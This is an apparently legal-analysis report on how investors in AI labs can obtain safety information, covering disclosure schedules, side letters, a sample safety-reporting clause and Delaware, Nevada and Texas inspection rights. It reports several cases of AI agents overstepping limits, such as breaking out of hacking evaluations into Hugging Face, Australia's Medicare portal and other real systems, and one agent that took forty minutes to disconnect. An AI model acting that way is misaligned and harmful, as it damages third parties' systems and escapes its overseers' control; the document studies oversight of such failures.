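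A claim under the contract can be easier. In the disclosure clause, the company also promises that its representations contain no false statements or misleading omissions, and an honest mistake can break that promise. NVCA's notes say that there is no consensus on how broad this clause should be, and that venture investors don't expect to sue over good-faith statements that turn out to be wrong. In practice, the clause may therefore matter more for the questions it prompts before closing than for later lawsuits.

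### Anthropic's Series F, G and H rounds

Anthropic sold shares in September 2025 (Series F), February 2026 (Series G) and May 2026 (Series H). Under the template, each round would have required new representations and a new schedule. Buyers therefore had three chances in nine months to ask about safety, compared with at most one at a company that raises money every two years.

Frequent rounds also let a repeat buyer compare the company's disclosures across them. If a threatened lawsuit or an officer's resignation appeared in the Series H schedule but not in the Series G schedule, the buyer would know roughly when it happened or came to light. A Series F buyer could have asked for the Capability Reports that Anthropic's safety policy then required. By May, Anthropic had replaced them with Risk Reports, and a buyer could have asked for the unpublished parts of those reports and for anything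 that had changed since February.

The Series H round shows how a lab could answer every question honestly and still leave out something important. Anthropic (2026) announced the round on 28 May. Its models' break-ins during hacking tests had begun by then, but Anthropic didn't discover them until July, so it couldn't have listed them. A buyer might have argued that a reasonable investigation would have found them, but they involved only a tiny fraction of its test runs. In May, the buyer could more usefully have asked whether anyone had checked the transcripts for contact with real systems. The answer would apparently have been no, or at least not thoroughly, and the buyer could then have asked for a thorough check before paying.

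Little is public about what the buyers asked. The law firm Gunderson Dettmer (2026) represented the four lead investors (Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia) and several others. Its team included specialists in data privacy, licensing and regulation, so someone probably reviewed those subjects. The firm doesn't mention any technical review of Anthropic's models. In Anthropic's announcement, the lead investors praise its growth, technology and staff but don't discuss test results. Companies rarely describe due diligence in such announcements, so these omissions are only weak evidence that nobody asked.

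Gunderson Dettmer says in a separate guide that investors typically prefer NVCA's versions of the financing documents. According to NVCA's notes, some lawyers deliver the schedule separately from the contract so that the company won't have to publish it when it files the contract for a listing. If the Series H contract followed NVCA's template, its schedule may therefore stay private even though Anthropic has since listed.

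### Buyers and holders who learn less

The company vouches for its answers only as of the date it gives them. If a lab's agent breaks into a hospital's network the day after closing, the lab doesn't have to update the schedule for investors who have already paid. Those investors have to rely on the financial reports and inspection rights that continue after closing. Even a later buyer in the same round may get old information. The template allows further sales for about 90 days after the first closing, and the parties can choose whether the representations must be true on the first closing date or on each closing date.

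Investors from earlier rounds get no new disclosure schedule when the company sells shares to someone else. They also can't sue under Rule 10b-5 just because a false statement persuaded them to keep their shares, since the Supreme Court has limited private lawsuits under the rule to people who bought or sold securities. A major investor can partly get around this by using its right to buy into the new round. Even a small purchase would make it a buyer under the new contract, and it would receive the same representations as the other buyers.

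A buyer can also give up its bargaining power by committing too early. Anthropic's Series H included $15 billion that large cloud companies had already promised, $5 billion of it from Amazon. Unless those promises were conditional, the companies would have had to ask their safety questions before committing, possibly months before the round closed.

When investors want more shares than a lab is selling, a small buyer that asks many questions risks losing its place to one that doesn't. It may rely on the lead investors' due diligence instead. But under the template, each buyer confirms that it isn't relying on the others, so the small buyer would have little recourse against the lead investors if they had never asked about safety.

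People who invest through a pooled vehicle, a company or fund that collects money from many people to buy one lab's shares, have even less direct access to the lab's disclosures. The lab makes its representations only to the vehicle, as the buyer. The vehicle's manager may have seen the data room but promised to keep its contents secret. The template also has each buyer state that it wasn't formed specifically to buy the shares, so many of these vehicles couldn't sign without an exception. A vehicle that bought shares from an employee instead would ordinarily get no representations from the lab, and the employee might know nothing about the latest tests.

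## Side letters and clauses about safety information

Besides asking questions before closing, a buyer with enough bargaining power can ask for a side letter that gives it a lasting right to safety information. Many venture funds already have a side letter that improves their access, although they wanted it because of pension law rather than safety.

### The management rights letter

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) puts strict duties on people who manage the assets of the US pension plans it covers. If such a plan invests in a venture fund, the law treats everything the fund owns as the plan's assets, unless an exemption applies. The fund's managing partner would then owe those duties in managing every startup investment in the portfolio, and the law would forbid certain transactions.

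Most funds would rather qualify for an exemption as a "venture capital operating company". According to the notes to NVCA's template management rights letter, at least half of such a fund's assets must be in venture capital investments. An investment in a company counts only if the fund's contract with the company lets it substantially participate in or influence management. The management rights letter is the contract that gives the fund this right. *What is a Management Rights Letter?*, by the law firm Wyrick Robbins, describes how the letter can surprise founders who think they have already negotiated these terms.

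The fund must also use its rights with at least one of its companies every year. Strictly Business Law Blog's *Venture Capital Term Sheet Negotiation* (2014) adds that the rights can't exist "only as a matter of form", though the company doesn't have to follow the fund's advice. This gives the fund a legal reason to hold meetings and ask questions, and asking about a failed test helps meet the requirement as much as asking about sales does.

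Besides regular consultation with management, the template letter gives the fund two rights that matter for safety records:

- The fund may examine the company's books and records, inspect its facilities, and request information on the general state of its finances and operations.
- A fund with no director on the board gets copies of board papers when the directors do. Its representative may also address the board about significant business issues, which the template's observer clause doesn't mention.

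Neither right depends on a minimum shareholding. A fund with too few shares to be a major investor could still use the letter to inspect a lab's records.

The exceptions are narrower too. The standard inspection clause lets a company withhold anything it reasonably considers confidential, while the letter lets it withhold only "highly confidential proprietary information". A lab's private set of hacking exercises clearly qualifies. Whether the score of 12 out of 40 qualifies is arguable. An entry recording that an engineer took forty minutes to disconnect an agent is confidential but doesn't seem proprietary. The researcher's email asking for a delay isn't obviously proprietary either, although the lab could argue that one email is neither a business record nor information about the "general status" of its operations.

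The directors may withhold board papers only if they decide in good faith, on a lawyer's advice, that this is reasonably necessary to protect privilege or highly confidential proprietary information, or for "other similar reasons". The last ground gives them some discretion.

A foreign fund's lawyers may want to remove the inspection and board-paper rights from the letter to avoid a US national security review, but NVCA warns that each removal makes the pension exemption less certain.

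A fund that wants better information rights should get them in a side letter. NVCA's investors' rights agreement cancels any other written or oral agreement on the same subject, apart from the main deal documents and side letters. If a lab's chief executive had promised by email to share incident reports, signing the agreement could cancel that promise.

### The Deployment Safety Board

The main known case of an investor helping to review a lab's models before release is the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft (2023) described it in a paper for the UK AI Safety Summit. The companies set its procedures in 2021 and agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its later use in products. For each review, staff prepared detailed papers on how they had identified, measured and managed the risks. These covered attempts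 to make the model misbehave and, where appropriate, outside evaluations. The board reviewed several models, including GPT-4.

These papers are close to the working files that investors can rarely see, and Microsoft had them before release. But Microsoft may have received them as a customer rather than as an investor, because it was putting OpenAI's models into its own products. A customer can ask its supplier for test results without owning shares.

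Microsoft's description of the board doesn't tie it to a particular contract. Microsoft put $2 billion into OpenAI in 2021, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, ‘amateur city’*, so the review could have been a term of that investment. The matching year is weak evidence for this, since the companies could equally have agreed to the review in a licence or informally.

Sworn testimony in 2026 suggested that the process had failed at least once. Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI from 2021 until the company disbanded her team in 2024, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit claiming that OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit purpose. According to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026), she said that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before the board had evaluated it. She didn't think the model posed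 a huge risk, but she was concerned about the need "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", as quoted in *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

Reports from the time partly support her. Fortune (2023) found that users in India appeared to have encountered the Bing chatbot months before its public launch. Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, based on "earlier models". That statement describes how the tests began and doesn't rule out a later switch to GPT-4.

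Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman once told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said no. Her account doesn't establish that this was the India case. If the company had required a written record of every exemption from review, she could have checked the claim.

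The joint board was still active when Microsoft described it on 26 October 2023, and the company expected the process to evolve. OpenAI has since given its own Safety and Security Committee the power to delay releases. The 2023 description is therefore poor evidence that the board still reviews models.

### Existing clauses that investors could copy

An investor that wants a contractual right to safety reports can start from NVCA's investors' rights agreement. The agreement contains several optional promises about how the company will behave, some of which require the company to tell investors when certain events happen.

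| Subject | What the company promises | What investors are entitled to hear |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Reasonable efforts, within 180 days, to identify sensitive data and systems, limit access, assess risks, add safeguards and train staff | Nothing |
| Bribery | To pay no bribes, fix known violations and keep internal controls | Information or certificates on request; prompt notice of enforcement action |
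| China-linked technology | Not to knowingly come under US limits on outbound investment without notice | Advance notice, where reasonably feasible |
| Critical technology (sample wording in a footnote) | To watch whether its work falls into a category that national security rules restrict | Prompt notice if it does |

The cybersecurity promise, which looks like the obvious one to adapt for AI safety, does not require a lab to tell its investors about a serious break-in.

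The bribery promise is a better starting point for a safety clause. It requires the company to supply information, with no exception for confidential material, although the words "information and/or certifications" may let the company send a signed certificate instead of documents. Its automatic notice would come too late for safety, because it depends on government action, which often comes long after the event. The critical technology wording has a more useful trigger, because it can depend on what the company's engineers have started to build.

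Investors could also add a model-testing policy to the template's list of policies that the board must approve. The board would then have to review the list every year. But the template doesn't require the company to send investors the policies, let alone evidence that staff follow them.

### Drafting a safety-reporting clause

The first choice in drafting a safety clause is which events trigger a report. Requiring reports of "any material safety incident" lets the lab decide what is material. It is better to name events an outsider could check, such as an AI agent accessing someone else's computer without permission. A clause that covers only incidents would miss test results and disagreements about safety, so each needs its own trigger.

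The deadline for reporting a safety event should run from the day the company learns of it, because a company can't report what it hasn't found. But this gives the company a reason not to look, so an investor could also ask for regular searches. Anthropic, for example, found its models' break-ins only when it searched old test transcripts.

A few lines are enough in the first days after an incident, when the lab may not know the cause. A later report can include test results and the text of an objection without naming the victim or explaining how to repeat the attack.

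If the report goes to every major investor, the recipients could include a competitor or what NVCA calls a "FOIA Party", an investor that may have to release information under public-records laws, such as a state university. The clause should therefore name its recipients. Under the template, naming an investor in a provision also means that nobody can amend the provision, as it applies to that investor, without that investor's consent.

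The template's confidentiality terms do not allow recipients to warn anyone about a danger, so a safety clause should at least allow them to report it to a public authority.

Investors can easily neglect the remedy for late reporting. If a lab reports a breach three months late, an investor may find it almost impossible to prove how much money the delay cost, so a right to send in an inspector is more useful than a claim for damages. The template's optional arbitration clause could also help, because arbitration may be more confidential than a court case, and a lab may be less resistant to handing over documents that won't become public.

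A short version might read:

> *Safety reports.* The Company shall notify each investor named in Schedule 1 (a "Safety Recipient") within ten days after an officer learns that (a) a Company model has entered another person's computer system without permission, (b) a model has crossed a danger threshold in the Company's safety policy, or (c) the Company has released a model despite a written objection from its head of safety. Within 45 days after the officer learns of the event, the Company shall provide the known cause, its response, the relevant test results and the text of any objection. It may remove names, legal advice and details that would help someone repeat the event. Safety Recipients may use a report only to manage their investment or to warn a public authority of a danger. If the Company misses a deadline, Safety Recipients may appoint an independent expert to inspect the underlying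 records at the Company's expense.

OpenAI discovered on 11 August 2026 that its agent had broken into Australia's Medicare statistics portal. If an officer learned of it that day, this clause would have required OpenAI to notify investors by 21 August, twenty days before it told the Australian government. A stricter clause could require the lab to notify the victim before its investors.

Investors would have learned less from the clause at Anthropic, which published its account of the break-ins six days after finding them. They would have benefited mainly from the later report, which would have included test results that the public account might have left out.

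The clause might not have covered GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI shelved that release, so the trigger for releasing a model over an objection would not have applied, and the model's failure to stay within its authorised limits might not count as crossing a threshold in the safety policy. An investor who wanted notice of such cases would need a fourth trigger, such as any safety-related delay of more than 30 days.

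### Objections to such a clause

Most investors can't make a lab agree to a clause about safety information. Even Microsoft, which had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI, couldn't get a full explanation when the board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he felt the directors "could have explained to me" what had happened, according to The Indian Express. But Microsoft was relying on goodwill, so its difficulty is also an argument for putting the duty to inform investors in writing. A lead investor in a slow round, or a cloud company whose computers the lab needs, has a fair chance of getting such a clause. A small fund in a popular round probably can't get one unless a larger investor negotiates for both.

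Labs will also worry about leaks. Removing technical details protects against a reader who wants to copy an attack, and a short list of recipients reduces the number of people who could leak the information. Companies can also restrict access within a large investor. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Lokmat Times, only a few teams at Microsoft had access to the inner workings of OpenAI's models. None of this protects the fact that a model failed a test, which a recipient could leak in one sentence and a competitor could use. A lab could reasonably insist on leaving out the names and planned release dates of unreleased models.

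The work seems manageable if the triggers are narrow. Anthropic would have written three notices for the incidents it found. Searching for the incidents took more work than the notices would have, and Anthropic did it without any known contractual duty to investors. The burden would be much heavier if the clause covered every near miss, because engineers and lawyers would have to check hundreds of reports, and investors would soon stop reading them.

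Some investors may not want to know about security incidents. A fund that learns of a break-in the lab has kept hidden could face insider trading claims if it sells shares to a buyer who hasn't heard about it. The template reduces this risk by letting the fund share confidential information with a prospective buyer who promises to keep it secret. If the fund instead buys more shares after learning of the break-in, it will struggle to claim later that the lab deceived it.

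Lawsuits by victims could be a bigger problem. Owning shares doesn't usually make an investor liable for what a company does. But a fund that relies on the pension exemption needs a contractual right to influence management substantially, and a plaintiff's lawyer could cite that right, along with unheeded warnings in the fund's files, to argue that the fund shares responsibility. The clause could let a fund decline safety reports, or it could send them to an independent expert who contacts investors only in serious cases. A fund that declines the reports would be safer in court but would lose the information it bargained for.

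The hardest criticism to answer is that people may stop writing problems down. If a written objection from the head of safety triggers a report to investors, a manager has a reason to tell them to raise it in person. This is less of a problem for incidents, because computers record much of what an agent does whether or not anyone writes a memo. For test results, the lab could promise to run a fixed set of tests before each release and keep the transcripts.

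Disagreement is not recorded automatically. An investor could ask for a clause requiring the head of safety to sign a statement before each release, either supporting it or giving reasons for not doing so. Releasing a model without the statement would breach the contract, so it would be harder for the head of safety to stay silent. Some heads of safety would sign a statement of support under pressure, which might leave investors more confident than they should be.

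## Inspection under Delaware Section 220

Most investors in an AI lab are too small to bargain for a safety clause, but Section 220 lets any stockholder of a Delaware corporation inspect some of its records, even with a single share. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, so their stockholders have this right unless they have waived it. A stockholder may still have to sue to see the records.

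### Making a demand

The stockholder first sends a sworn written demand to the company's main place of business or its registered office in Delaware. Someone who holds shares through a nominee, such as a broker, must enclose proof of ownership. A lawyer who makes the demand for a client must enclose a power of attorney.

Courts enforce these formalities. McCarter & English's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Strict Enforcement of Section 220 Procedural Requirements* describes a case in which stockholders of FloSports alleged that the company had stopped holding stockholder meetings and sharing financial information. They demanded inspection several times but lost in two courts because they hadn't followed the procedure.

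People who invest in a lab through a pooled vehicle probably can't demand to inspect the lab's records. The vehicle owns the shares, so its manager decides whether to do so.

The letter must give a proper purpose, meaning one reasonably related to the person's interest as a stockholder. Valuing shares and investigating possible mismanagement are proper purposes, but helping a competitor isn't. Valuation is easier to justify than investigating mismanagement because it requires no suspicion of wrongdoing. Reed Smith's *Delaware Court of Chancery Interprets Senate Bill 21's Amended Books and Records* points out that funds often need to value their holdings for their own reports or for a sale. A fund could argue that a delayed model release affects the value of its shares, but it would struggle to explain why it needs a researcher's email to calculate that value.

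The stockholder must also describe the purpose and the records with "reasonable particularity". Wright (2025) decided in *Moran v. Unation, Inc* that this is a low threshold. The description only has to let the company understand why the stockholder is asking and what to look for. A request for "everything about safety" would probably fail, but one for the minutes of board meetings since January at which directors discussed AI agents leaving a test network should pass.

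A company that agrees to an inspection can set conditions. It may restrict how the stockholder uses the documents and redact passages unrelated to the stated purpose. It may also require that any later lawsuit on the subject treat everything it handed over as part of the complaint. For example, if the stockholder then quotes a line about a failed test, the judge can also read a passage showing that the directors ordered a fix.

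If the company refuses, or doesn't reply within five business days, the stockholder can sue in the Court of Chancery. According to Wright, the court aims to resolve these cases in 60 to 90 days. Wright's own case took about six months, although the company never defended it.

### Evidence of possible wrongdoing

A stockholder who wants to investigate wrongdoing must show a "credible basis" for suspecting it. In the leading case, *Lebanon County Employees' Retirement Fund v. AmerisourceBergen Corporation*, stockholders of a drug distributor asked for records to find out whether it had broken the law. The company had spent more than $1 billion on lawsuits and investigations over opioids, according to the Court of Chancery's ruling. It refused to provide any records, and the court sided with the stockholders.

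Delaware's Supreme Court upheld that ruling in 2020, holding that stockholders need only show possible mismanagement that would warrant further investigation. They don't have to prove that the mismanagement happened or that they could win a lawsuit over it.

Later cases show that this can take little evidence. *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (Holmes, Crough and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 case in which Amazon stockholders relied on lawsuits and investigations over alleged anticompetitive conduct. The Supreme Court held that such proceedings can be enough before a ruling on the merits, provided they have advanced beyond untested allegations.

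Press reports can also be enough. A&O Shearman's *Del. Supreme Court Expands Section 220 Evidence Rules* (2026) describes a demand by a stockholder in the media company Paramount, made after news reports suggested that its controlling stockholder had blocked a sale of the company so that she could sell her own interest first. The trial judge accepted articles from reputable publications that relied on anonymous sources. The Supreme Court upheld the decision three to two in March 2026. Rosenello and Brown, of the law firm Skadden, report that the court also allowed evidence from after the demand in exceptional circumstances.

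The Paramount ruling helps investors in AI labs, since outsiders often learn about safety disputes from anonymous sources. A *Wall Street Journal* report that a lab had shelved a model after bad test results could support a demand. The stockholder would still need some reason to suspect that directors or executives had acted wrongly, because shelving the model could just as well mean they were doing their jobs.

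Before 2025, a stockholder who passed this test could sometimes get emails. The statute didn't define "books and records", and courts would look beyond formal board papers if those weren't enough, as in *KT4 v. Palantir*, where the company did much of its business by email. Cooley complains in *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025) that courts "steadily expanded" the statute to emails and texts, some many years old, but Morris James describes such material in *Scarantino v. The Trade Desk, Inc* (2026) as the exception under the older law.

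### The closed list since March 2025

On 25 March 2025, Delaware amended Section 220 to define "books and records" as a list of nine categories. The table lists the charter and bylaws together, and adds examples of what an investor might learn about safety from each category.

| Record | How far back | Substitute if the company has none? | What it might contain about safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter and current bylaws | Not applicable | No | The public benefit the company must pursue |
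| Minutes of stockholder meetings, and written consents | Three years | Yes | An answer to a stockholder's question about testing |
| Messages to stockholders generally | Three years | No | A public benefit statement |
| Minutes of the board and its committees, and records of their actions | No set limit | Yes | A discussion of whether to delay a release |
| Materials given to the board or a committee in connection with its actions | No set limit | No | The risk summary behind a vote |
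| Annual financial statements | Three years | Yes | A lawsuit over an incident |
| Agreements giving stockholders certain control rights | No set limit | No | An investor's veto over a release |
| Independence questionnaires for directors and officers | No set limit | Only at listed companies | A director's ties to a cloud provider |

The court can't order a company to produce anything else unless one of two exceptions applies.

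The first exception covers missing records. If the company has no board minutes, for example, the court may order it to produce their "functional equivalent", but only as far as the stockholder's purpose requires. A lab whose board met without keeping minutes might have to hand over a director's notes or an email summarising the decision. The exception doesn't cover missing board materials. If executives brief directors on a failed test without giving them anything in writing, the stockholder can't use the exception to ask for the test report instead.

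The second exception covers other specific records. The stockholder must show a "compelling need" for them and prove by clear and convincing evidence that they are necessary and essential to the purpose. This means showing that the claim is highly probable, rather than just more likely than not, which is the usual standard in civil cases. A stockholder would usually have to meet this higher standard to get a test transcript, an incident log or a researcher's email, because such records aren't on the list unless they reached the board.

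The law firm McDermott Will & Emery warned before the amendment passed that stockholders would be left with documents "typically prepared by counsel and sterilized of pertinent information". That may be too harsh on board papers, which directors need to make decisions. But lawyers often review minutes, and a company that expects a demand has a reason to keep them short.

### The first rulings

The early decisions under the new text come from magistrates in the Court of Chancery. A judge can review their reports, so these decisions are useful guides but don't settle the law.

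The stockholder did best in *Moran*. Robert Moran was the former chief executive and largest outside stockholder of Unation, which runs an event-finding website. He had paid $6 a share, and the company later sold shares at $3. He said the chairman had refused to show him detailed accounts even when Moran was chief executive. Unation didn't send a lawyer to court, so Wright accepted Moran's allegations as true.

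Wright gave Moran most of the listed records but limited the board papers to three years. He also ordered Unation to produce its tax returns, its share ownership tables and the records behind its valuations. Together, these could give a reader much the same information as annual accounts, which was his test for a functional equivalent. He found that Moran had also met the harder test for other specific records.

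Two of Wright's interpretations would help an investor in a lab. He held that a stockholder doesn't have to identify each document by its author, date and subject line, since someone who has never seen the files is unlikely to know these details. He also doubted that "compelling need" adds anything to the requirement that records be necessary and essential. However, nobody argued the company's side, so another judge may be less favorable to stockholders.

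A stockholder can also meet the harder test after a trial. Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Interprets New Section 220* (2026) reports that in *Trematerra v. The Affinity Project*, decided two weeks before *Moran*, a magistrate ordered the production of additional documents to a stockholder who wanted to value shares. Requests for financial records are easier to justify than requests for emails because an appraiser can explain exactly why a valuation needs them.

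The ruling most relevant to safety records, from August 2026, arose from the private equity firm Thoma Bravo's agreement to buy Dayforce, a payroll software company, for about $12.3 billion. Dayforce told its stockholders that no executive had discussed a future job with the buyer before the deal was signed. But after the announcement, its chief executive, David Ossip, said "I'm going nowhere". Three stockholders suspected that the company had misled them, and Dayforce gave them 54 documents.

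Mitchell (2026), in *City of Pontiac Police and Fire Retirement System v. Dayforce, Inc*, agreed that they had a credible basis for suspicion but gave them only part of what they wanted:

- They couldn't see informal messages about Ossip's job. They hadn't shown that these were the only meaningful source of the information.
- They couldn't see notes or emails about private board sessions that the minutes barely described. A gap in the minutes didn't prove that other records existed or that the stockholders needed them.
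- They could see business plans and financial forecasts that the board had reviewed at four meetings.

Suppose a lab's minutes record only that directors "discussed the timing of the release" in a private session. Under Mitchell's reasoning, a stockholder who suspects that the head of safety objected can't get the emails just because the minutes are thin. The stockholder would need evidence that a particular exchange exists and contains something the board papers don't. A former employee's testimony might provide such evidence, but few stockholders have a witness like that.

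Suing over the underlying wrongdoing too early can also defeat a stockholder's inspection request. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Mu v. GenScript Corporation* (2026), the magistrate held that a stockholder had lost his purpose for inspection by filing a full lawsuit first. She also found that he hadn't met the test for additional records, and refused his later request for bank statements and invoices.

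### A safety briefing without a vote

Much of what a board hears about safety may not lead to a vote. For example, an executive might show the directors ten slides on a model's hacking ability and take questions, with no vote afterward. It isn't clear whether a stockholder can inspect those slides under Section 220.

The wording of the list favours the company. It includes minutes of "any meeting" of the board, but materials only if the board received them "in connection with actions taken". That phrase would have no effect if the list covered every slide shown to directors. On this reading, the stockholder can inspect the minutes of a briefing at which the board took no action, but not the slides.

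A stockholder could reply that the connection doesn't have to be immediate. If directors saw the slides in May and approved the budget for the model's release in June, the slides arguably informed the June vote. The directors may also have acted at the briefing, for example by telling management to run more tests.

*Dayforce* partly supports each side. The board reviewed the forecasts at meetings between October 2024 and May 2025, months before the company announced the deal, and Mitchell found that they had informed the board's consideration of the deal. But Mitchell ordered Dayforce to produce them under the harder test for additional records, without deciding whether they were already on the list. A stockholder who wants safety slides should therefore argue both that the slides are listed board materials and that there is a compelling need for them.

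Holmes and colleagues advise companies to attach important board materials to the minutes. A company that does so would find it hard to argue that its board slides fall outside Section 220's list of records.

### Failures of oversight

Directors can be personally liable for failing to oversee a company. Lawyers call a suit on this ground a Caremark claim, after a 1996 case. A stockholder must show either that the directors made no good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring the company's central risks, or that they had one and consciously ignored its warnings. Bad luck or poor judgment isn't enough. Investigating such a failure is a proper purpose under Section 220, and probably the most natural one for a stockholder concerned about safety.

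*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) arose after contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people. The company made little besides ice cream, yet its board had no food safety committee and no regular time set aside to discuss food safety. Management had received warnings about contamination, but the board's minutes contained no record of them. Delaware's Supreme Court let the claim proceed, even though managers reported to the board on general operations.

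Cleary Gottlieb's *Caremark Claims on the Rise Fueled by Section 220 Demands* identifies four more cases in the year and a half after *Marchand* in which the Court of Chancery let oversight claims proceed. The stockholders had first used Section 220 in all but one of the five cases, counting *Marchand*.

The Boeing case in 2021 followed two crashes of the 737 MAX that killed 346 people. The court found that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and didn't regularly discuss safety. It also found support for the claim that directors had treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The stockholders based their complaint on more than 44,000 documents that Boeing had given them under the older version of Section 220. The directors' insurers later paid $237.5 million to settle.

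Stockholders would probably get far fewer documents today, but the closed list would still include some of the most damaging evidence in both cases. If three years of a company's minutes never mention its main safety risk, a court can infer that the directors never discussed it. The listed documents are therefore more useful for showing that a board neglected a risk than for finding out what engineers knew.

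A stockholder in an AI lab would argue that harm from its models is as central a risk to the business as contaminated food was to Blue Bell's. Delaware's courts don't appear to have ruled on this yet. A lab with a safety committee and regular briefings would be hard to sue for having no monitoring system, so the stockholder would need evidence that directors ignored a warning. Courts have dismissed some oversight claims even when the risk was critical to the company's business, as Skadden's December 2022 newsletter on Delaware law noted.

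### A demand after the Hugging Face breach

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents in one of OpenAI's hacking evaluations broke into Hugging Face. METR, which investigated the agents' behaviour, reported on 26 August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Suppose a small stockholder in OpenAI's operating company, who hasn't waived the right to inspect, demands to inspect its records on Monday 19 October. The stockholder's stated purpose is to investigate whether directors failed to oversee how the company contained its agents.

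The stockholder needs a credible basis for suspecting people of wrongdoing, and the attack only shows that the agents misbehaved. METR's account would help because it suggests that the company's controls failed on a large scale. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the breach. But a new inquiry is weaker evidence than the cases against Amazon, some of which had survived early challenges in court.

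The stockholder could also cite the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June. OpenAI didn't discover that breach until August, which suggests that the company had no reliable way to notice when an agent left its test environment. The late discovery also means that the breach can't have been a warning that directors ignored in July. The standard is low enough that the stockholder would probably meet it, although OpenAI could fairly argue that none of this implicates the directors.

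The next question is which records the stockholder could get:

| Record | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Minutes of the operating company's board meetings about the attack | Available, perhaps with some passages blacked out |
| A paper asking that board to approve money for new controls | Available if the board acted on it |
| Slides from a briefing that led to no vote | Open to argument |
| Minutes of the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | Probably not available |
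| The agents' transcripts and the incident log | Not available without a compelling need |
| An engineer's email in June warning that the test network was insecure | Not available without a compelling need |
| Lawyers' advice about the attack | Usually withheld as privileged |

The Safety and Security Committee's records would be the hardest for a stockholder to obtain. Section 220 covers the minutes of the company's own board committees and some records of its subsidiaries, but not the records of a controlling owner. Because the committee belongs to the nonprofit Foundation, the stockholder might get only the minutes recording whatever summary the operating company's directors heard.

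Even thin minutes could be useful, because if the operating company's board never discussed containing agents before July, the stockholder would have the beginnings of an oversight claim like the one in *Marchand*. OpenAI would presumably answer that the Foundation's committee was the monitoring system. It is a difficult question whether a company's directors can rely on a committee of its nonprofit owner in this way, and the stockholder might need the committee's minutes to answer it.

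The engineer's email has the best chance of meeting the harder test. If a witness or a published report described the email, the stockholder could ask for that exchange and argue that the board papers don't show whether executives knew of the danger. Without such evidence, the request would be much like the one Mitchell refused in *Dayforce*. The transcripts would be harder to justify because they show how the agents behaved and contain little about the directors.

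If OpenAI didn't reply by 26 October, the stockholder could sue the next day. A case that took 60 to 90 days would end between late December and late January. *Dayforce* took nearly seven months from the complaint to Mitchell's report, and at that pace the stockholder would wait until May 2027. METR's account of what the agents did would have been public long before then, so the inspection would mainly be useful for learning what the directors knew about it.

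### The public benefit statement

Stockholders in a Delaware public benefit corporation also receive one document that they don't have to ask for, the statement that Section 366 requires at least every two years. It covers the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects as well as the public benefit, and must include:

- the objectives the board has set for promoting that benefit and those interests
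- the standards the board has adopted for measuring progress
- objective facts, based on those standards, about how well the company has met the objectives
- an assessment of its success

The board chooses the standards, so it decides how informative the statement is. A lab could measure its progress by the number of safety papers it publishes, and report 60 papers without mentioning that its latest model completed 12 of 40 hacking exercises. If it instead measured how often its models leave their test environments, it would have to report facts about that. The law doesn't require a company to hire an outside auditor or publish the statement, although the company's charter or bylaws can.

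The statement could also give stockholders access to more records under Section 220. Because it is a communication to stockholders generally, someone who has just bought shares can request any statement from the past three years. Adopting the standards is a board action, so the papers the board received for that decision should also be open to inspection. A stockholder could use them to see whether directors had rejected a stricter measure of safety. The stockholder would still need a proper purpose, such as investigating whether the statement was misleading.

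OpenAI's operating company became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, so its first statement may not be due until October 2027, more than a year after the Hugging Face attack.

Stockholders may find it hard to sue over what they learn from an inspection. If a public benefit corporation is unlisted, only holders of at least 2% of its shares can sue its directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit. At the $1.25 trillion valuation that OpenAI was seeking in December 2026, 2% would be worth $25 billion. At a listed company such as Anthropic, $2 million of shares is enough.

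### Nevada and Texas

Section 220 doesn't cover xAI, which began as a Nevada company, or SpaceX, which is a Texas corporation. SpaceX moved to Texas after a Delaware court struck down Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla, as PLUS's *Delaware Legislature Rebalances Corporate Law* explains. Nevada and Texas both make inspection harder for small investors.

| State | Who may inspect | Main records | Emails |
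|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware | Any stockholder with a proper purpose | The closed list, including board minutes and some board materials | Only with a compelling need |
| Nevada | Holders of at least 15%, for financial records | Accounts and other financial records | Not part of the usual right |
| Texas | Holders of at least 5%, or anyone who has held shares for six months, with a proper purpose | Books, records of account, minutes and share transfer records | Excluded, unless the email itself carries out a company action |

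Nevada's statute would have been of little use to xAI's outside investors before SpaceX absorbed the company. Investors who had held their shares for six months or owned 5% could ask for basic documents such as the articles and bylaws. A 15% stake would have cost tens of billions of dollars and added only the right to inspect financial records. That right does not apply to listed companies or to companies that send stockholders detailed annual accounts.

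An investor who wants xAI's safety records must now request them from SpaceX under Texas law. Someone who bought shares when SpaceX listed on 12 June 2026 would meet the six-month holding requirement on 12 December. Texas courts can also order an inspection for a stockholder who has held shares for less time but proves a proper purpose.

The Texas right covers minutes, so a stockholder could use it to check whether SpaceX's directors had discussed a failed test of one of xAI's models. Unlike Delaware's list, it doesn't expressly cover board papers, though a stockholder could argue that "books" includes them. It also doesn't mention subsidiaries, so SpaceX might be able to refuse a request for documents that only xAI holds.

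In 2025, Texas excluded emails, text messages and social media posts from the records that stockholders can inspect, unless they carry out an action by the company. A researcher's email objecting to a release would almost certainly be excluded, but an email in which directors formally approve the release might not be. The same law lets a listed company reject an inspection demand if it reasonably determines that the demand is connected with a pending lawsuit between the company and the stockholder.

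## How information rights are waived, amended and ended

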